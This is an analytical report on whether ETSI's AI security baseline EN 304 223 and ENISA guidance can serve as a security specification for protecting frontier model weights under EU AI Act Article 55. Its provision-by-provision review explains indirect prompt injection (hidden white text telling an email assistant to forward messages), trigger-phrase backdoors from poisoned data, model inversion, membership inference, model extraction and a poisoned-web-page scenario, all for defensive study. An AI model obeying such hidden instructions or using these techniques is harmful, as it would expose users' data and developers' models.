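# ETSI and ENISA baselines for securing AI models, and what they offer a frontier model security specification

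## Background: the legal duty, the two bodies and their kinds of document

European Union law requires companies that offer the most capable AI models on the EU market to protect those models against cyberattack, but it does not specify how. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), which writes standards, and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, both publish technical documents on AI security. A security team responsible for such a model needs to know which of these documents, if any, set out what protections to build and how strong to make them.

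### Model weights and four security aims

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available or under development. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses the term similarly. Developers train such a model with software that repeatedly adjusts a very large set of numbers until the model's outputs fit the training data. These numbers, called the model weights, are stored in files. Anyone with a copy of the files and suitable hardware can run the model without having paid to train it.

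The loss goes beyond money. A developer that serves its model over the internet can watch for misuse, cut off a customer or withdraw the model altogether. None of that reaches a thief who holds the weights, and the thief can also train the model further to remove its habit of refusing dangerous requests. Nobody can recall a copy. (Some developers publish their weights on purpose, and for them secrecy is beside the point.)

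Keeping weights secret is only one of the aims that people have in mind when they speak of securing AI. It helps to hold four apart:

- keeping the weights secret, so that no outsider or disloyal employee can copy them;
- keeping the data and the model untampered, for example against data poisoning, in which an attacker slips malicious material into the training data;
- keeping the service running when someone tries to overload or disable it;
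- resisting manipulation through inputs, such as a prompt that talks the model out of its rules.

A measure that serves one of these aims may do nothing for another, so a document on "AI security" may offer little protection against theft. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (European Standard EN 304 223, 2025) requires developers to release cryptographic hashes of any model components they share. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes whenever the file changes, so the recipient can detect tampering, but it does not stop anyone from copying the file. The standard's introduction gives risks such as data poisoning and indirect prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that the model reads) as reasons why AI needs special attention. Theft of weights is not among its examples, although one later provision does mention weights.

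### The duty in Article 55

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, puts extra duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", or systemic-risk models for short. Paragraph 1(d) of the EU AI Act's *Article 55* requires them to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act sets no technical level for this protection and names no class of attacker it must withstand, no test and no minimum set of controls. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 115* gives more detail. It lists accidental leakage, unauthorised releases, circumvention of safety measures, cyberattacks and model theft as risks to consider, and suggests securing weights, algorithms, servers and data sets through measures such as cyber and physical access controls. But a recital explains a law and creates no duty of its own,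 and this one limits its suggestions to what is appropriate to the circumstances and risks.

The Act defines systemic risk by a model's "high-impact capabilities" and their possible effects on matters such as public health, security and fundamental rights. Most frontier models on the EU market will presumably fall into this category, but "frontier model" and "model with systemic risk" do not mean the same thing. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before it puts them on the market, but Recital 115 refers to protection "along the entire model lifecycle". The two passages leave unclear how long before release the duty begins, which matters because weights are worth stealing from the day training ends, if not earlier.

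Article 55 came into force on 2 August 2025. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, did not change it. According to the European Commission, its supervision and enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand information and access to a model, require a provider to reduce risks, restrict or recall the model, and fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. A provider that underestimates what is "adequate" runs a financial risk, so it has good reason to want a technical document it can point to.

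### Who belongs to ETSI and ENISA, and what each may publish

ETSI is an independent, not-for-profit standards body for information and communications technology. It is one of three European standardisation organisations that EU law recognises, and *The Standards Ecosystem* (ETSI, 2023) lists the other two as CEN and CENELEC. ETSI (2026) counts more than 900 members from over 60 countries: large and small companies, research institutions, governments and public bodies. The members decide what to standardise, and their representatives write most of the drafts. According to ETSI, a proposal for a new standard needs the support of at least four members and the agreement of the relevant group. Companies that will have to apply a standard can therefore sit on the committee that drafts it.

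For AI security, that committee is the Technical Committee on Securing Artificial Intelligence (TC SAI), which brings together network operators, technology manufacturers, end users, governments and regulators. It began as an Industry Specification Group, a type of working group that ETSI can set up quickly. Such groups may not take on work covered by a standardisation request, which is the European Commission's formal order for standards in support of a law. ETSI (2023) gave this restriction as the reason for turning the group into a full committee in October 2023, and named the future AI Act among the laws the committee might now support. The change made TC SAI eligible for standardisation requests but did not bring any, because the Commission decides which standards to request and from whom.

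ETSI (2023) reported that the new committee first met on 4 December 2023 and adopted 11 work items, some inherited from the old group. Its scope is wider than protecting models. ETSI's *TC SAI* page lists four areas: securing AI from attack, countering threats from AI, using AI to strengthen defences, and the safety of AI in society.

ENISA, by contrast, is an EU agency that companies cannot join. Its *Who we are* page dates the agency to 2004. Each member state appoints one member of its Management Board and the Commission appoints two, all with voting rights, according to *Chapter III* in the law firm Hannes Snellman's online edition of the relevant Act. ENISA says the board approves its work programme and appoints its executive director. Governments and the Commission therefore control what ENISA works on, while industry takes part through consultation.

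ENISA's powers come from the European Parliament and Council's *Cybersecurity Act* (2019). Article 8 gives the agency the task of publishing guidelines and developing good practices on cybersecurity requirements for digital products, services and processes. ENISA must also "facilitate the establishment and take-up" of European and international standards, which means supporting other bodies' standards, not adopting its own. A company that ignores ENISA's guidance does not break the law merely by doing so. ENISA comes closest to rule-making in certification, where it prepares candidate schemes (sets of rules under which an assessor can certify a product or service) for the Commission to adopt.

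This mandate may change, because in January 2026 the European Commission proposed in *The Cybersecurity Act 2* (2026) to repeal and replace the 2019 Act. In its Action Plan of July 2026, the Commission also asks ENISA for new guidance on protection against AI-powered threats and on the secure use of AI in cybersecurity work. That guidance will concern hospitals, power companies and others facing attackers who use AI, not the security of AI models themselves.

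### Reports, specifications and standards

ETSI's documents differ in who has approved them and whether they may contain requirements, though they look alike and have similar numbers. ETSI's *Standards, Specifications and Reports* describes the types.

A Technical Report (TR) explains or advises, and the technical committee that drafted it also approves it. An example is TR 104 221, ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Problem Statement* (2025). Under ETSI's drafting rules, a report may not contain wording that implies a requirement, so a TR contains nothing for a company to comply with or breach. The same holds for the Group Reports that the old industry group issued. These include ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Problem Statement* (2020), which has the same title as the later TR, and ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Data Supply Chain Security* (2021).

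A Technical Specification (TS) does contain requirements. ETSI uses this type when it wants requirements available quickly, and again only the drafting committee has to approve the document. An example is TS 104 050, *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Threat Ontology and definitions* (2025).

A European Standard (EN) has to pass a wider vote. National standards bodies hold a public enquiry and then a vote weighted by country, and ETSI publishes the standard if at least 71% of the weighted votes are in favour. The national bodies must then adopt it as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting standards. For EN 304 223, the deadline for both was 30 September 2026. ETSI published an earlier version of this baseline as a Technical Specification in April 2025. Its promotion to EN means that national bodies across Europe have approved the text, but their approval doesn't indicate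 how strict it is.

An EN becomes a harmonised standard, with legal effect, when the Commission has requested it in support of a law and then cited it in the EU's Official Journal. ETSI's guide to writing standards includes a sample foreword for a harmonised standard on radio equipment. The sample names the Commission's request and the directive behind it, and states that once the standard is cited, compliance with it will confer a "presumption of conformity" with the directive's corresponding requirements. The foreword of EN 304 223 gives only the committee and the dates of adoption, and does not mention a Commission request or a presumption of conformity.

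Presumption of conformity means that anyone who follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal duties it covers. If a radio complies with the cited standard, its maker does not have to prove separately that it satisfies the directive, and an authority that disagrees has to show why. Article 55(2) of the EU AI Act gives providers of systemic-risk models the same benefit, but only "to the extent that those standards cover those obligations". For example, a harmonised standard that covered only poisoned training data would give a provider no presumption that it had met its duty to protect its weights from theft. Until a harmonised standard is published, providers may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance. A provider that follows neither has to show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". It could cite EN 304 223 as evidence of sensible practice, but the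 Commission could still find that evidence insufficient.

### "Shall", "should" and the problem of exactness

In ETSI documents, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation, which ETSI expects users to follow unless they have a strong reason not to. ETSI bans "must" except in direct quotations. A "shall" binds only those who claim to conform to the standard or are held to it by a contract or statute, because an ETSI document is not itself law.

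EN 304 223 contains both requirements ("shall") and recommendations ("should"). If a developer's weights or training data may need to stay secret, the developer "shall put proportionate protections in place", so a developer that leaves its confidential weights unprotected does not conform to the standard. Developers and the organisations that deploy their systems "should use independent security testers" with relevant skills, but a developer with a good reason to test in-house can still conform.

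The provision on weights seems to fall short of ETSI's guide for authors, which says that every requirement should be testable, at least in principle. The guide gives the example of a device that "shall respond immediately" to a message, which cannot be tested until the author replaces "immediately" with a time limit such as "within 30ms". The provision similarly leaves open how much protection is "proportionate", so two assessors could agree that it is mandatory but disagree about whether the same developer complies.

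A baseline sets minimum security requirements for every organisation in scope, whatever its size or risk, so it has to be somewhat loose to fit them all. A security specification is exact enough for two competent assessors to agree whether a developer meets it. EN 304 223 is, by its own description, a baseline, so it would be unfair to fault it for lacking that precision. A company with a frontier model to protect may still need a security specification.

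### The main documents, 2020 to 2026

ETSI's industry group and ENISA both issued early documents on AI security in December 2020. ENISA started with threats, then published controls, a general framework and a review of existing standards. *ENISA publications on AI and cybersecurity*, a post on the Commission website Futurium, describes this series.

| Date | Body | Document | Content |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
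| December 2020 | ETSI | GR SAI 004, Problem Statement | Group Report on the problem of securing AI |
| December 2020 | ENISA | AI Cybersecurity Challenges | Threat landscape: ways to attack and manipulate AI |
| August 2021 | ETSI | GR SAI 002, Data Supply Chain Security | Group Report on the security of data supplied to AI |
| December 2021 | ENISA | Securing Machine Learning Algorithms | Attacks on machine learning, with controls against them |
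| March 2023 | ENISA | Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation | Review of standards in view of the proposed AI Act |
| June 2023 | ENISA | Multilayer Framework for Good Cybersecurity Practices for AI | Guidance on applying existing security practice to AI |
| June 2024 | EU legislators | AI Act | Law; Article 55(1)(d) contains the cybersecurity duty |
| January 2025 | ETSI | TR 104 221, Problem Statement | Technical Report with the title of the 2020 document |
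| March 2025 | ETSI | TS 104 050, AI Threat Ontology and definitions | Technical Specification on threats and terms |
| April 2025 | ETSI | TS 104 223 | The baseline as a Technical Specification |
| December 2025 | ETSI | EN 304 223 | The baseline as a European Standard |
| July 2026 | European Commission | Action Plan on Cybersecurity and AI | Policy plan; gives ENISA new tasks on AI-powered threats |
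| July 2026 | European Parliament and Council | Digital Omnibus on AI | Amends the AI Act; leaves Article 55 unchanged |

Of the ETSI and ENISA documents in the table, only the last three from ETSI are of a type that may contain requirements, and two of those are versions of the same baseline.

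## How a UK code of practice became a European standard

Nearly all the wording of EN 304 223 comes from the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, a voluntary document dated 31 January 2025 and written for any organisation that builds or deploys AI. The government had also made most of the decisions about how strict the provisions should be before ETSI received the text.

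### From the 2023 guidelines to a draft code

The Code grew out of the November 2023 guidelines for secure AI system development. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) led their development with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. According to the UK government's *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*, 23 agencies and ministries contributed to the guidelines, and agencies from 18 countries endorsed them.

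The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) turned this advice into a draft code with numbered provisions. The draft used "shall" and "should" as standards bodies do, because DSIT already planned to offer the text to ETSI as the basis for a global standard. DSIT accepted comments from 15 May to 9 August 2024.

DSIT supported the need for a code with a survey of 350 UK businesses that used AI or were considering it. The survey found that 47% had no security practices specific to AI, and another 13% were unsure. When asked whether they expected particular security features from AI suppliers, 39% said no and 33% didn't know. A minimum set of security practices would plausibly help such firms. The draft code also covered "all AI technologies, including frontier AI", but a survey of ordinary adopters provides little evidence of what a company needs to protect a frontier model.

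### The consultation

The UK's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025) reports 123 responses, 68% of them from organisations. Of the 116 respondents who answered the main question, 80% supported a voluntary code followed by a global standard, 11% opposed it and 9% didn't know. Support for the individual principles ranged from 83% to 90%. Of the 72 organisations that said where their headquarters were, only 7%, or about five, were in Europe outside the UK.

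Some opponents saw no need for another document. techUK (2024), the British technology industry's trade association, said most of the members who contributed to its response did not want a new national code. Other opponents wanted mandatory requirements straight away. The government cited the 80% and kept to its plan. It also promised separate legislation with binding requirements for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI systems", so it did not intend the Code to be the only set of rules for frontier developers.

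Respondents' most persistent request was for more detail. When DSIT asked whether the draft was detailed enough to improve security, 45% of 107 respondents said yes, 32% said no and 23% didn't know. Even among those who said yes, the most common comment was a request for more detail, including sub-provisions and guidance. The UK government described the 45% as "a majority" and commissioned an implementation guide. It declined to add the requested sub-provisions to the Code, partly because "we did not want to make it prescriptive". Organisations can comply with the Code without following the guide.

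In the consultation, the government also asked about further risks, "such as those linked to Frontier AI", and 46% of 99 respondents had some to raise. The government replied that its risk assessment already covered many of them and that quite a few were outside the Code's scope.

### What changed between the draft and the Code

The counts below include sub-provisions, and treat a provision as a requirement if it contains at least one "shall".

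| | Draft code, May 2024 | UK Code, January 2025 | TS 104 223, April 2025 | EN 304 223, December 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Principles | 12 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Provisions | 73 | 72 | 72 | 72 |
| Requirements ("shall") | 43 | 49 | 49 | 49 |
| Other provisions | 30 | 23 | 23 | 23 |
| References listed as necessary | no such list | no such list | 21 | 0 |
| Roles linked to the AI Act | no | no | yes | yes |

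The Code is stricter than the draft, judging by the verbs alone. It adds a principle on disposing of data and models, a requirement to design systems that withstand adversarial attacks, and a provision on confidential weights. The draft mentioned weights only in an example about importing models from third parties.

Several of the draft's recommendations became requirements in the Code. Developers must now release cryptographic hashes, which the draft only recommended documenting. Organisations that deploy AI must give users guidance and keep logs, but the logging requirement is vaguer than the recommendation it replaced. The draft recommended logging all inputs and outputs, whereas the Code requires logging "system and user actions", so an operator that records logins and configuration changes but no prompts could arguably comply.

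Other provisions changed in the opposite direction. The draft required operators to be able to restore a compromised system to a known good state, and required developers to check that the system contains the controls specified by whoever is responsible for the data. The Code only recommends these measures.

Some of the most important changes don't show up in the count because the provisions kept the word "shall". The draft required developers and operators to "adopt appropriate access controls" for their models, data, interfaces and training pipelines. In the Code, they "shall evaluate their organisation's access control frameworks and identify appropriate measures". Taken literally, a developer could meet this provision by identifying appropriate measures without adopting them, though it would still fail other provisions, including the one on weights. The Code also strengthened the rule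 on separate development environments, which now need technical controls to enforce separation and least privilege (giving each person or program only the access it needs). But the provision that dealt most directly with who can reach the model, an obvious first defence against theft, requires less than it did in the draft.

The draft also required a review of security awareness material at least every six months, which the Code changed to "regularly". The UK government said it had removed all specific time periods so that the provisions would not be "overly prescriptive". An assessor can check a six-month interval but must judge what counts as "regularly". ETSI's own advice to authors on testable wording supports the more specific version.

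For a frontier developer, the most regrettable deletion may be the requirement to record attackers' possible motives and routes of attack. The government moved this to the implementation guide, again to avoid being too prescriptive. The Code still requires a threat analysis, but not this record, which would have shown an assessor whom the developer was defending against. The government also removed the draft's recommendation of red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Some respondents had found the testing provisions too detailed and pointed out that there was no agreed international framework for red teaming. The Code recommends independent security testers but does not specify that they should attack the system.

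### Why the UK chose ETSI, and what ETSI changed

The UK government gave three reasons for choosing ETSI: industry has a key role there, the standards are free, and the process is usually fast. The government also had experience at ETSI, where it had led the work on an earlier report on data supply chains. Some respondents wanted it to concentrate on efforts elsewhere, and it replied that it would take part in those too.

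ETSI published TS 104 223 in April 2025, about three months after the Code, and kept all 72 provisions with the same requirements and recommendations. Most of its changes adapted a British document for a wider readership. It changed "UK consumers" to "consumers" and added a note to the table of roles that a Developer can be a "provider" under the EU AI Act. It also removed a table of typical British cases that showed companies whether the Code applied to them.

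The light editing left traces of the original. In the table of roles in both the TS and the EN, ETSI explains that the End-users group exists "because the voluntary Code has placed expectations on" the other roles, without saying which code it means. The slip does not affect compliance, but it will puzzle a reader who knows only the EN.

Two cross-references could cause more trouble. One refers readers to the clause on supply chains for details on securing data. The other refers them to the clause on infrastructure for provisions on open source, but that clause contains none. Similar references appear in the May 2024 draft but not in the January 2025 Code, so ETSI's editors may have worked partly from an older version. Both cross-references remain in the European Standard.

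A more substantial change between the TS and the draft EN was the status of 21 outside documents. The TS listed them as "necessary for the application of the present document". They included ISO/IEC 27001, a widely used standard for managing information security, but also corporate frameworks from Google, Cisco and Amazon and a beta version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A strict reader could have concluded that complying with the TS depended on one AI company's draft policy. The draft EN lists all 21 as background reading, "not required for conformance".

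### The vote and its effects

The NCSC wanted the TS upgraded to a European Standard to align it with the AI Act, according to its *Cyber Security of AI Code of Practice and Technical Standard*. ETSI submitted the draft for a combined public enquiry and vote, which ran from 8 September to 8 December 2025. The British Standards Institution represented the UK. Hall's *Working towards a European baseline for secure AI* reports that the UK's AI Standards Hub also held an online consultation session on 6 November. ETSI adopted the standard on the day the vote closed and published it as version 2.1.1 that same month.

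The vote gave the provisions a stronger status without changing what organisations have to do. The EN has the same provisions as ETSI TS 104 223, with the same verbs, although ETSI (2026) presented it as "reinforcing the principles introduced in" that specification.

Several national standards bodies adopted the EN well before the deadline of 30 September 2026. Estonia's edition has been valid since 31 December 2025, and its catalogue entry lists no associated directive or regulation. Slovenia published its edition on 6 January 2026. Serbia, which is not an EU member, published SRPS ETSI EN 304 223 on 31 March 2026. These three adoptions do not show whether every country met the deadline. There were probably few conflicting national standards to withdraw, since the UK government had found in 2024 that existing standards work included little on baseline security for AI.

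The UK government says on the Code's web page, *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025), that it will update the Code and its guide to mirror ETSI's versions. In January 2026, techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026) said the update would come "soon", but in May 2026 the page still showed no change since 31 January 2025. The delay makes little practical difference, because a company that meets the Code's provisions already meets nearly the same provisions in the EN.

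### What a voluntary text gains and loses as a standard

Hall, a DSIT official, expects companies to cite the EN in internal policies, supplier requirements and procurement, and to find it easier to produce evidence for audits. This seems right, because a buyer in Estonia can put a national standard into a contract more comfortably than a British policy document. A provision in the text also helps it spread, since developers and operators who work with an outside provider "should ensure" that the provider follows it. Since ETSI took over, that means the ETSI document instead of the Code.

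Hall also describes the provisions as "clear, testable requirements", which is harder to accept. Some provisions fit that description, such as the duty to publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities. But the government deliberately avoided making the Code prescriptive, and ETSI added neither the missing intervals nor a definition of "proportionate". Loose wording does more harm in a standard that a customer or assessor applies to another organisation than in a voluntary code that each organisation interprets for itself.

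A standard is also harder to revise than the Code. The UK government said in 2024 that it would review the Code as the technology, risks and regulations changed, and update it if necessary, which it can do on its own authority. A revised EN presumably has to go through national bodies again, and the last vote took three months even though it didn't change the provisions.

The move to ETSI also separated the text from the documents that were supposed to accompany it. The UK government described the Code as an addendum to its code of practice for software. In the 2024 draft it had gone further, expecting organisations to follow both the software code and another on cyber governance as a minimum. EN 304 223 mentions neither, and ISO/IEC 27001 is now only background reading, so the EN does not require any general security standard alongside its own provisions. That matters for weight theft because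 a thief may not need an attack specific to AI. A stolen password or an unpatched server could be enough. A company with sound general security loses nothing by the separation, but an assessor working only from EN 304 223 has no detailed list of ordinary controls to check.

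## What EN 304 223 requires, principle by principle

The 72 provisions of EN 304 223 fill only six of its 16 pages. ETSI groups them under 13 principles, and the principles into five phases of an AI system's life: design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. Each principle is little more than a heading, such as "Secure the infrastructure", and the provisions under it set out the duties.

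### How to read a provision

The provision on model weights, number 5.2.1-4.2, has all the parts that a provision can have:

| Part | Wording | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Condition | "Where training data or model weights could be confidential" | Excludes weights that a developer has published |
| Who | "Developers" | Excludes a company that only runs someone else's model |
| Force | "shall" | Makes this a requirement |
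| Action | "put ... protections in place" | Names a task but no particular measure |
| Qualifier | "proportionate" | Leaves the amount of protection to judgement |

The number shows where the provision belongs. Clause 5 contains all the provisions, clause 5.2 covers the development phase, and clause 5.2.1 covers the first principle in that phase, which is Principle 5 overall. The final "4.2" means the second sub-provision under provision 4. There are 51 main provisions and 21 sub-provisions, and "shall" is equally binding in both.

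ETSI defines five stakeholder groups, including Developers, who create or adapt a model or system; System Operators, who deploy or maintain it; and Data Custodians, who control permissions for the data and look after its integrity. A frontier company that trains a model and serves it from its own infrastructure will usually hold all three of these roles, so it can pass few duties on to anyone else.

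The other two groups hardly matter for compliance. End-users have one duty, to protect sensitive data, which is odd because the definition of end-users includes ordinary consumers. The standard defines "affected entities" as people and technologies "not directly affected by AI systems", which is almost the opposite of what the name suggests. They appear in only one recommendation, about help after a security incident.

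Of the 49 provisions that contain a "shall", four also contain a "should", so only part of each is a requirement.

| Phase | Principle | Clause | Provisions | With "shall" | Only "should" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Design | 1. Awareness of threats | 5.1.1 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Design | 2. Design for security | 5.1.2 | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| Design | 3. Threats and risks | 5.1.3 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Design | 4. Human responsibility | 5.1.4 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
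| Development | 5. Assets | 5.2.1 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Development | 6. Infrastructure | 5.2.2 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Development | 7. Supply chain | 5.2.3 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Development | 8. Documentation | 5.2.4 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Development | 9. Testing | 5.2.5 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Deployment | 10. Communication with users | 5.3.1 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Maintenance | 11. Updates | 5.4.1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Maintenance | 12. Monitoring | 5.4.2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
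| End of life | 13. Disposal | 5.5.1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | | | 72 | 49 | 23 |

All six provisions on the supply chain are requirements, but only three of the ten on testing and monitoring are. The standard requires an organisation to prepare and document its defences, but only recommends most of the work of checking that they are effective.

### Staff training and secure design

Principle 1 requires organisations to add AI security to their existing training, fit it to each person's job and update it as new threats appear. Training helps because engineers are unlikely to design against attacks they have never heard of, though the principle does not target any particular attack.

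Under Principle 2, a company deciding whether to build a system has to document what the system is for, which security risks it brings and how to reduce them. Data Custodians have to ensure that the intended use suits the sensitivity of the training data, because a model can reveal parts of that data. For example, a hospital might reasonably give its own doctors a model trained on patient records, but it would be reckless to turn the same model into a public chatbot.

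Provision 5.1.2-2 is more ambitious, requiring Developers and System Operators to ensure that their systems can "withstand adversarial AI attacks". ETSI defines such an attack as an attempt to manipulate a model through specially crafted inputs, and no known method guarantees that a large language model will resist every attempt. ETSI acknowledges in Provision 5.1.3-4 that "a higher level of risk will remain" in AI systems despite controls. The two provisions are compatible only if "withstand" means something like "resist to a reasonable degree", and the standard does not define that degree.

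Indirect prompt injection illustrates the problem. A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably tell them apart. Suppose an assistant summarises a user's email. An attacker sends the user a message containing an instruction, hidden in white text on a white background, to forward the last ten messages to an outside address. When the user asks for a summary, the assistant may follow that instruction, and the attacker would get the messages without needing the user's password.

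None of the provisions mentions this attack. Provision 5.1.2-6 is probably the most useful against it, because it limits an AI system's permissions on other systems to those it needs for its function. An assistant that can read mail but not send it cannot forward anything, although the hidden text could still make it write a false summary. ETSI's companion *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025) similarly justifies the provision on the grounds that attackers can coerce systems that act on their own and that nobody can fully predict what such systems will do.

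### Threat modelling and human oversight

Threat modelling means working out who or what might harm a system, how, and what would prevent the harm. Provision 5.1.3-1 requires Developers and System Operators to analyse threats and manage risks. It recommends, but does not require, that they review the analysis regularly and cover attacks specific to AI, of which it gives three examples. A developer that considered only stolen passwords and unpatched servers could therefore arguably still conform.

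An attacker may use data poisoning just to make the model worse. A more careful one installs a backdoor by planting examples that teach the model to behave normally except when a rare trigger phrase appears. Ordinary tests are unlikely to contain the phrase, so the model passes them.

In model inversion, an attacker works backwards from a model's outputs to sensitive information in its training data. For example, if a face recognition system returns a confidence score for each name, an attacker can submit a blank image, change it slightly, keep any change that raises one person's score, and repeat this thousands of times. The image may come to resemble that person's face, even though the attacker has never seen a photograph of them.

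Membership inference has the narrower aim of finding out whether a particular record was in the training data. Models tend to be more confident about examples they were trained on, so an attacker who has someone's record can submit it and compare the model's confidence with its confidence on similar records that were not in the training data. If the model was trained on an addiction clinic's patient records, a positive result reveals that the person was a patient there. EN 304 223 uses the term "membership inference" without defining it, and ETSI defines only the broader "inference attack" in its guide.

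None of these attacks requires a copy of the weights or gives the attacker one. The words "such as" leave the list open, so weight theft belongs in the analysis too, but a developer could analyse all three named attacks without considering it.

Principle 3 also requires organisations to reconsider threats whenever they add or change a setting. Developers have to manage the risks of functions that a system does not need. For example, if a text-only help desk runs on a model that also accepts images, an attacker can try to hide instructions in a picture. If Developers cannot resolve a threat, System Operators have to be told about it and have to pass the information on to End-users. The standard only recommends a detailed description of the risk, its possible effects and what to do about it, so a brief warning would satisfy the requirement.

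Principle 4 concerns the people who supervise an AI system. Four of its five provisions are recommendations. Under the other, an organisation that relies on human oversight to control a risk must provide technical measures that make the oversight work. For example, if a clerk has to approve every payment an AI system proposes, the screen should show enough about each payment for the clerk to spot a bad one.

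### Protecting assets and infrastructure

Principle 5 first requires Developers, System Operators and Data Custodians to list their assets, including how they connect, and to have processes to track, authenticate and secure them and to control versions. Training a large model can leave behind many intermediate copies of the weights, and a security team can't protect copies it doesn't know about. Version control also helps against tampering, because the team can compare a suspicious file with an earlier version.

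Provision 5.2.1-4 requires organisations to protect sensitive data, "such as training or test data", against unauthorised access, without a qualifier such as "reasonable". The sub-provision on weights is qualified by the word "proportionate". The standard leaves open whether weights also count as sensitive data under provision 5.2.1-4, but ETSI's guide includes model parameters (another name for the weights) in that category. If that reading is right, a developer would have to meet the unqualified requirement for confidential weights as well.

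System Operators also have to adapt their disaster recovery plans to attacks on AI. Recovery is harder than with ordinary software because harmful data may have entered the model months before anyone noticed, and every backup since then may contain the damage. ETSI says in the guide that restoring an earlier version may sometimes be impossible, and that the organisation then has to train a new model. That may help to explain why ETSI only recommends being able to restore a known good state.

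Principle 6 covers infrastructure. Its provision on access control is weak, but several of its other duties are more definite. Developers and System Operators must publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities, and must create, test and maintain incident and recovery plans. An assessor can easily check that the policy and plans exist.

Developers that let customers use a model through an API, an interface for other people's software, also have to apply controls against attacks made through it. In one such attack, model extraction, an attacker sends a very large number of queries, records the answers and trains a second model to imitate them. This produces an approximate copy of the model without breaking into the developer's systems.

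The standard gives rate limits as an example of a control. They make extraction slower and more expensive, and can also slow down an attacker trying to poison a model that learns from its users. ETSI does not specify a limit, and the guide suggests only "X requests per minute per user". A cap of 60 a minute would still allow one account 86,400 requests a day, and an attacker can open many accounts. ETSI therefore also suggests analysing how customers use the API, since a sudden rise in repetitive queries can indicate extraction.

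Provision 5.2.2-3 requires separate environments for development and model tuning. Training data from non-public sources may exist only in the training and development environments, so an intruder who breaks into a server that answers customers' requests should find none of it. This separation works less well for weights, because they have to be available wherever the model runs.

### The supply chain

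An attacker who cannot reach a developer directly may be able to tamper with something the developer downloads. Some AI model file formats can contain code that runs when someone opens the file, so a malicious model can take over the computer that loads it. A downloaded model can also have a backdoor trained into it.

Principle 7 requires Developers and System Operators to follow secure software supply chain processes and to re-run evaluations on any released model they intend to use. Re-running an evaluation can expose a model that performs worse than its supplier claimed or that somebody has crudely altered. It is much less likely to expose a backdoor, because the evaluator doesn't know the trigger.

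The standard lets a System Operator choose a poorly documented or poorly secured model if it justifies the choice in writing. The standard's example of a justification is that no other supplier existed. The operator also has to assess the risk, add mitigating controls and share the documentation with End-users. This is a sensible compromise for a small company with few alternatives. A frontier developer could use the same exception, but it would find it harder to show that it had no other choice.

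France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, says AI supply chains rest on computing capacity, models and software libraries, and data. Principle 7 mainly covers models and libraries, and other principles cover data. The standard gives computing capacity the least attention. It requires organisations to carry out due diligence on external providers, including cloud companies, but only recommends that cloud contracts support compliance with the infrastructure requirements. A developer that keeps its weights on rented machines may depend on its cloud contract as much as on its own controls.

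### Documentation, hashes and a poisoned web page

Principle 8 is about records. Developers have to keep an audit trail of their system's design and their maintenance plans.

The hashes that Developers must release with shared components protect against one attack, the replacement of a genuine file with an altered one, and they have two limits. First, an attacker who can replace a file on a download page may also be able to replace the hash printed beside it. A digital signature is stronger because only someone with the developer's secret key can produce it. The draft of the UK Code, from which ETSI took the text, had mentioned "cryptographic hashes or signatures", but according to the UK government's *Government response to the Call for Views* (2025), officials removed that wording after feedback and wrote the new provision around hashes. Second, a hash can't reveal damage that occurred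 before the developer calculated it, so the hash of an already poisoned model will still match.

The provisions on training data deal with that earlier damage. Suppose an attacker takes over a small programming website and adds advice that looks helpful but contains a security flaw. A developer's crawler, the software that collects web pages, copies the page on 3 March, and the attacker restores the original text on 10 March. The developer trains a model on the collected pages and releases it in September. In November, a researcher reports that the site carried malicious advice between 1 and 10 March.

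If the developer recorded each page's address and collection date, it can search for the site and find that it copied the page on 3 March, when the malicious text was online. A copy from 20 February would have been harmless. The developer needs the date to tell which version it has, unless it kept the text itself, and it may not find the page at all without the address.

But the standard does not require such a record. Provision 5.2.4-2 requires Developers to document how they obtained public training data, where it came from and how they use it in the model. The next sub-provision only recommends recording the address, date and time, although it describes them as a "minimum". A developer that wrote "public websites on programming, collected by our crawler in spring" could argue that it had met the requirement, but it could not answer the researcher. Crawlers can record addresses and times,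 so the recommendation should be easy to follow when a developer collects its own data. It is harder to follow for data obtained from someone who kept no such records.

Once the developer has found the page, other provisions apply. The developer must have contingency plans for security risks, particularly those it cannot fix with an update. If it cannot remove the page's effect from the model, System Operators and then End-users must be told about the threat. The standard does not specify whether the developer must withdraw the model or train a new one.

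The protection before training is weaker. Provision 5.2.1-4.1 requires the organisation to check and sanitise data, which means cleaning it of errors and malicious content, and to do so again when it revises the model in response to user feedback or continuous learning. But the provision names no method, and the extent of the checks depends on the organisation's access to the data and where the data is stored. It does not require the developer in the example to use only trusted sites, compare copies of a page from different dates or have a person review a sample, so the malicious advice might well have passed whatever checks the developer chose.

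ETSI acknowledges that poisoned data is likely to be discovered after training "(if at all)". Its approach makes sense if nobody can reliably filter so much text, but it depends on somebody noticing the attack and reporting it.

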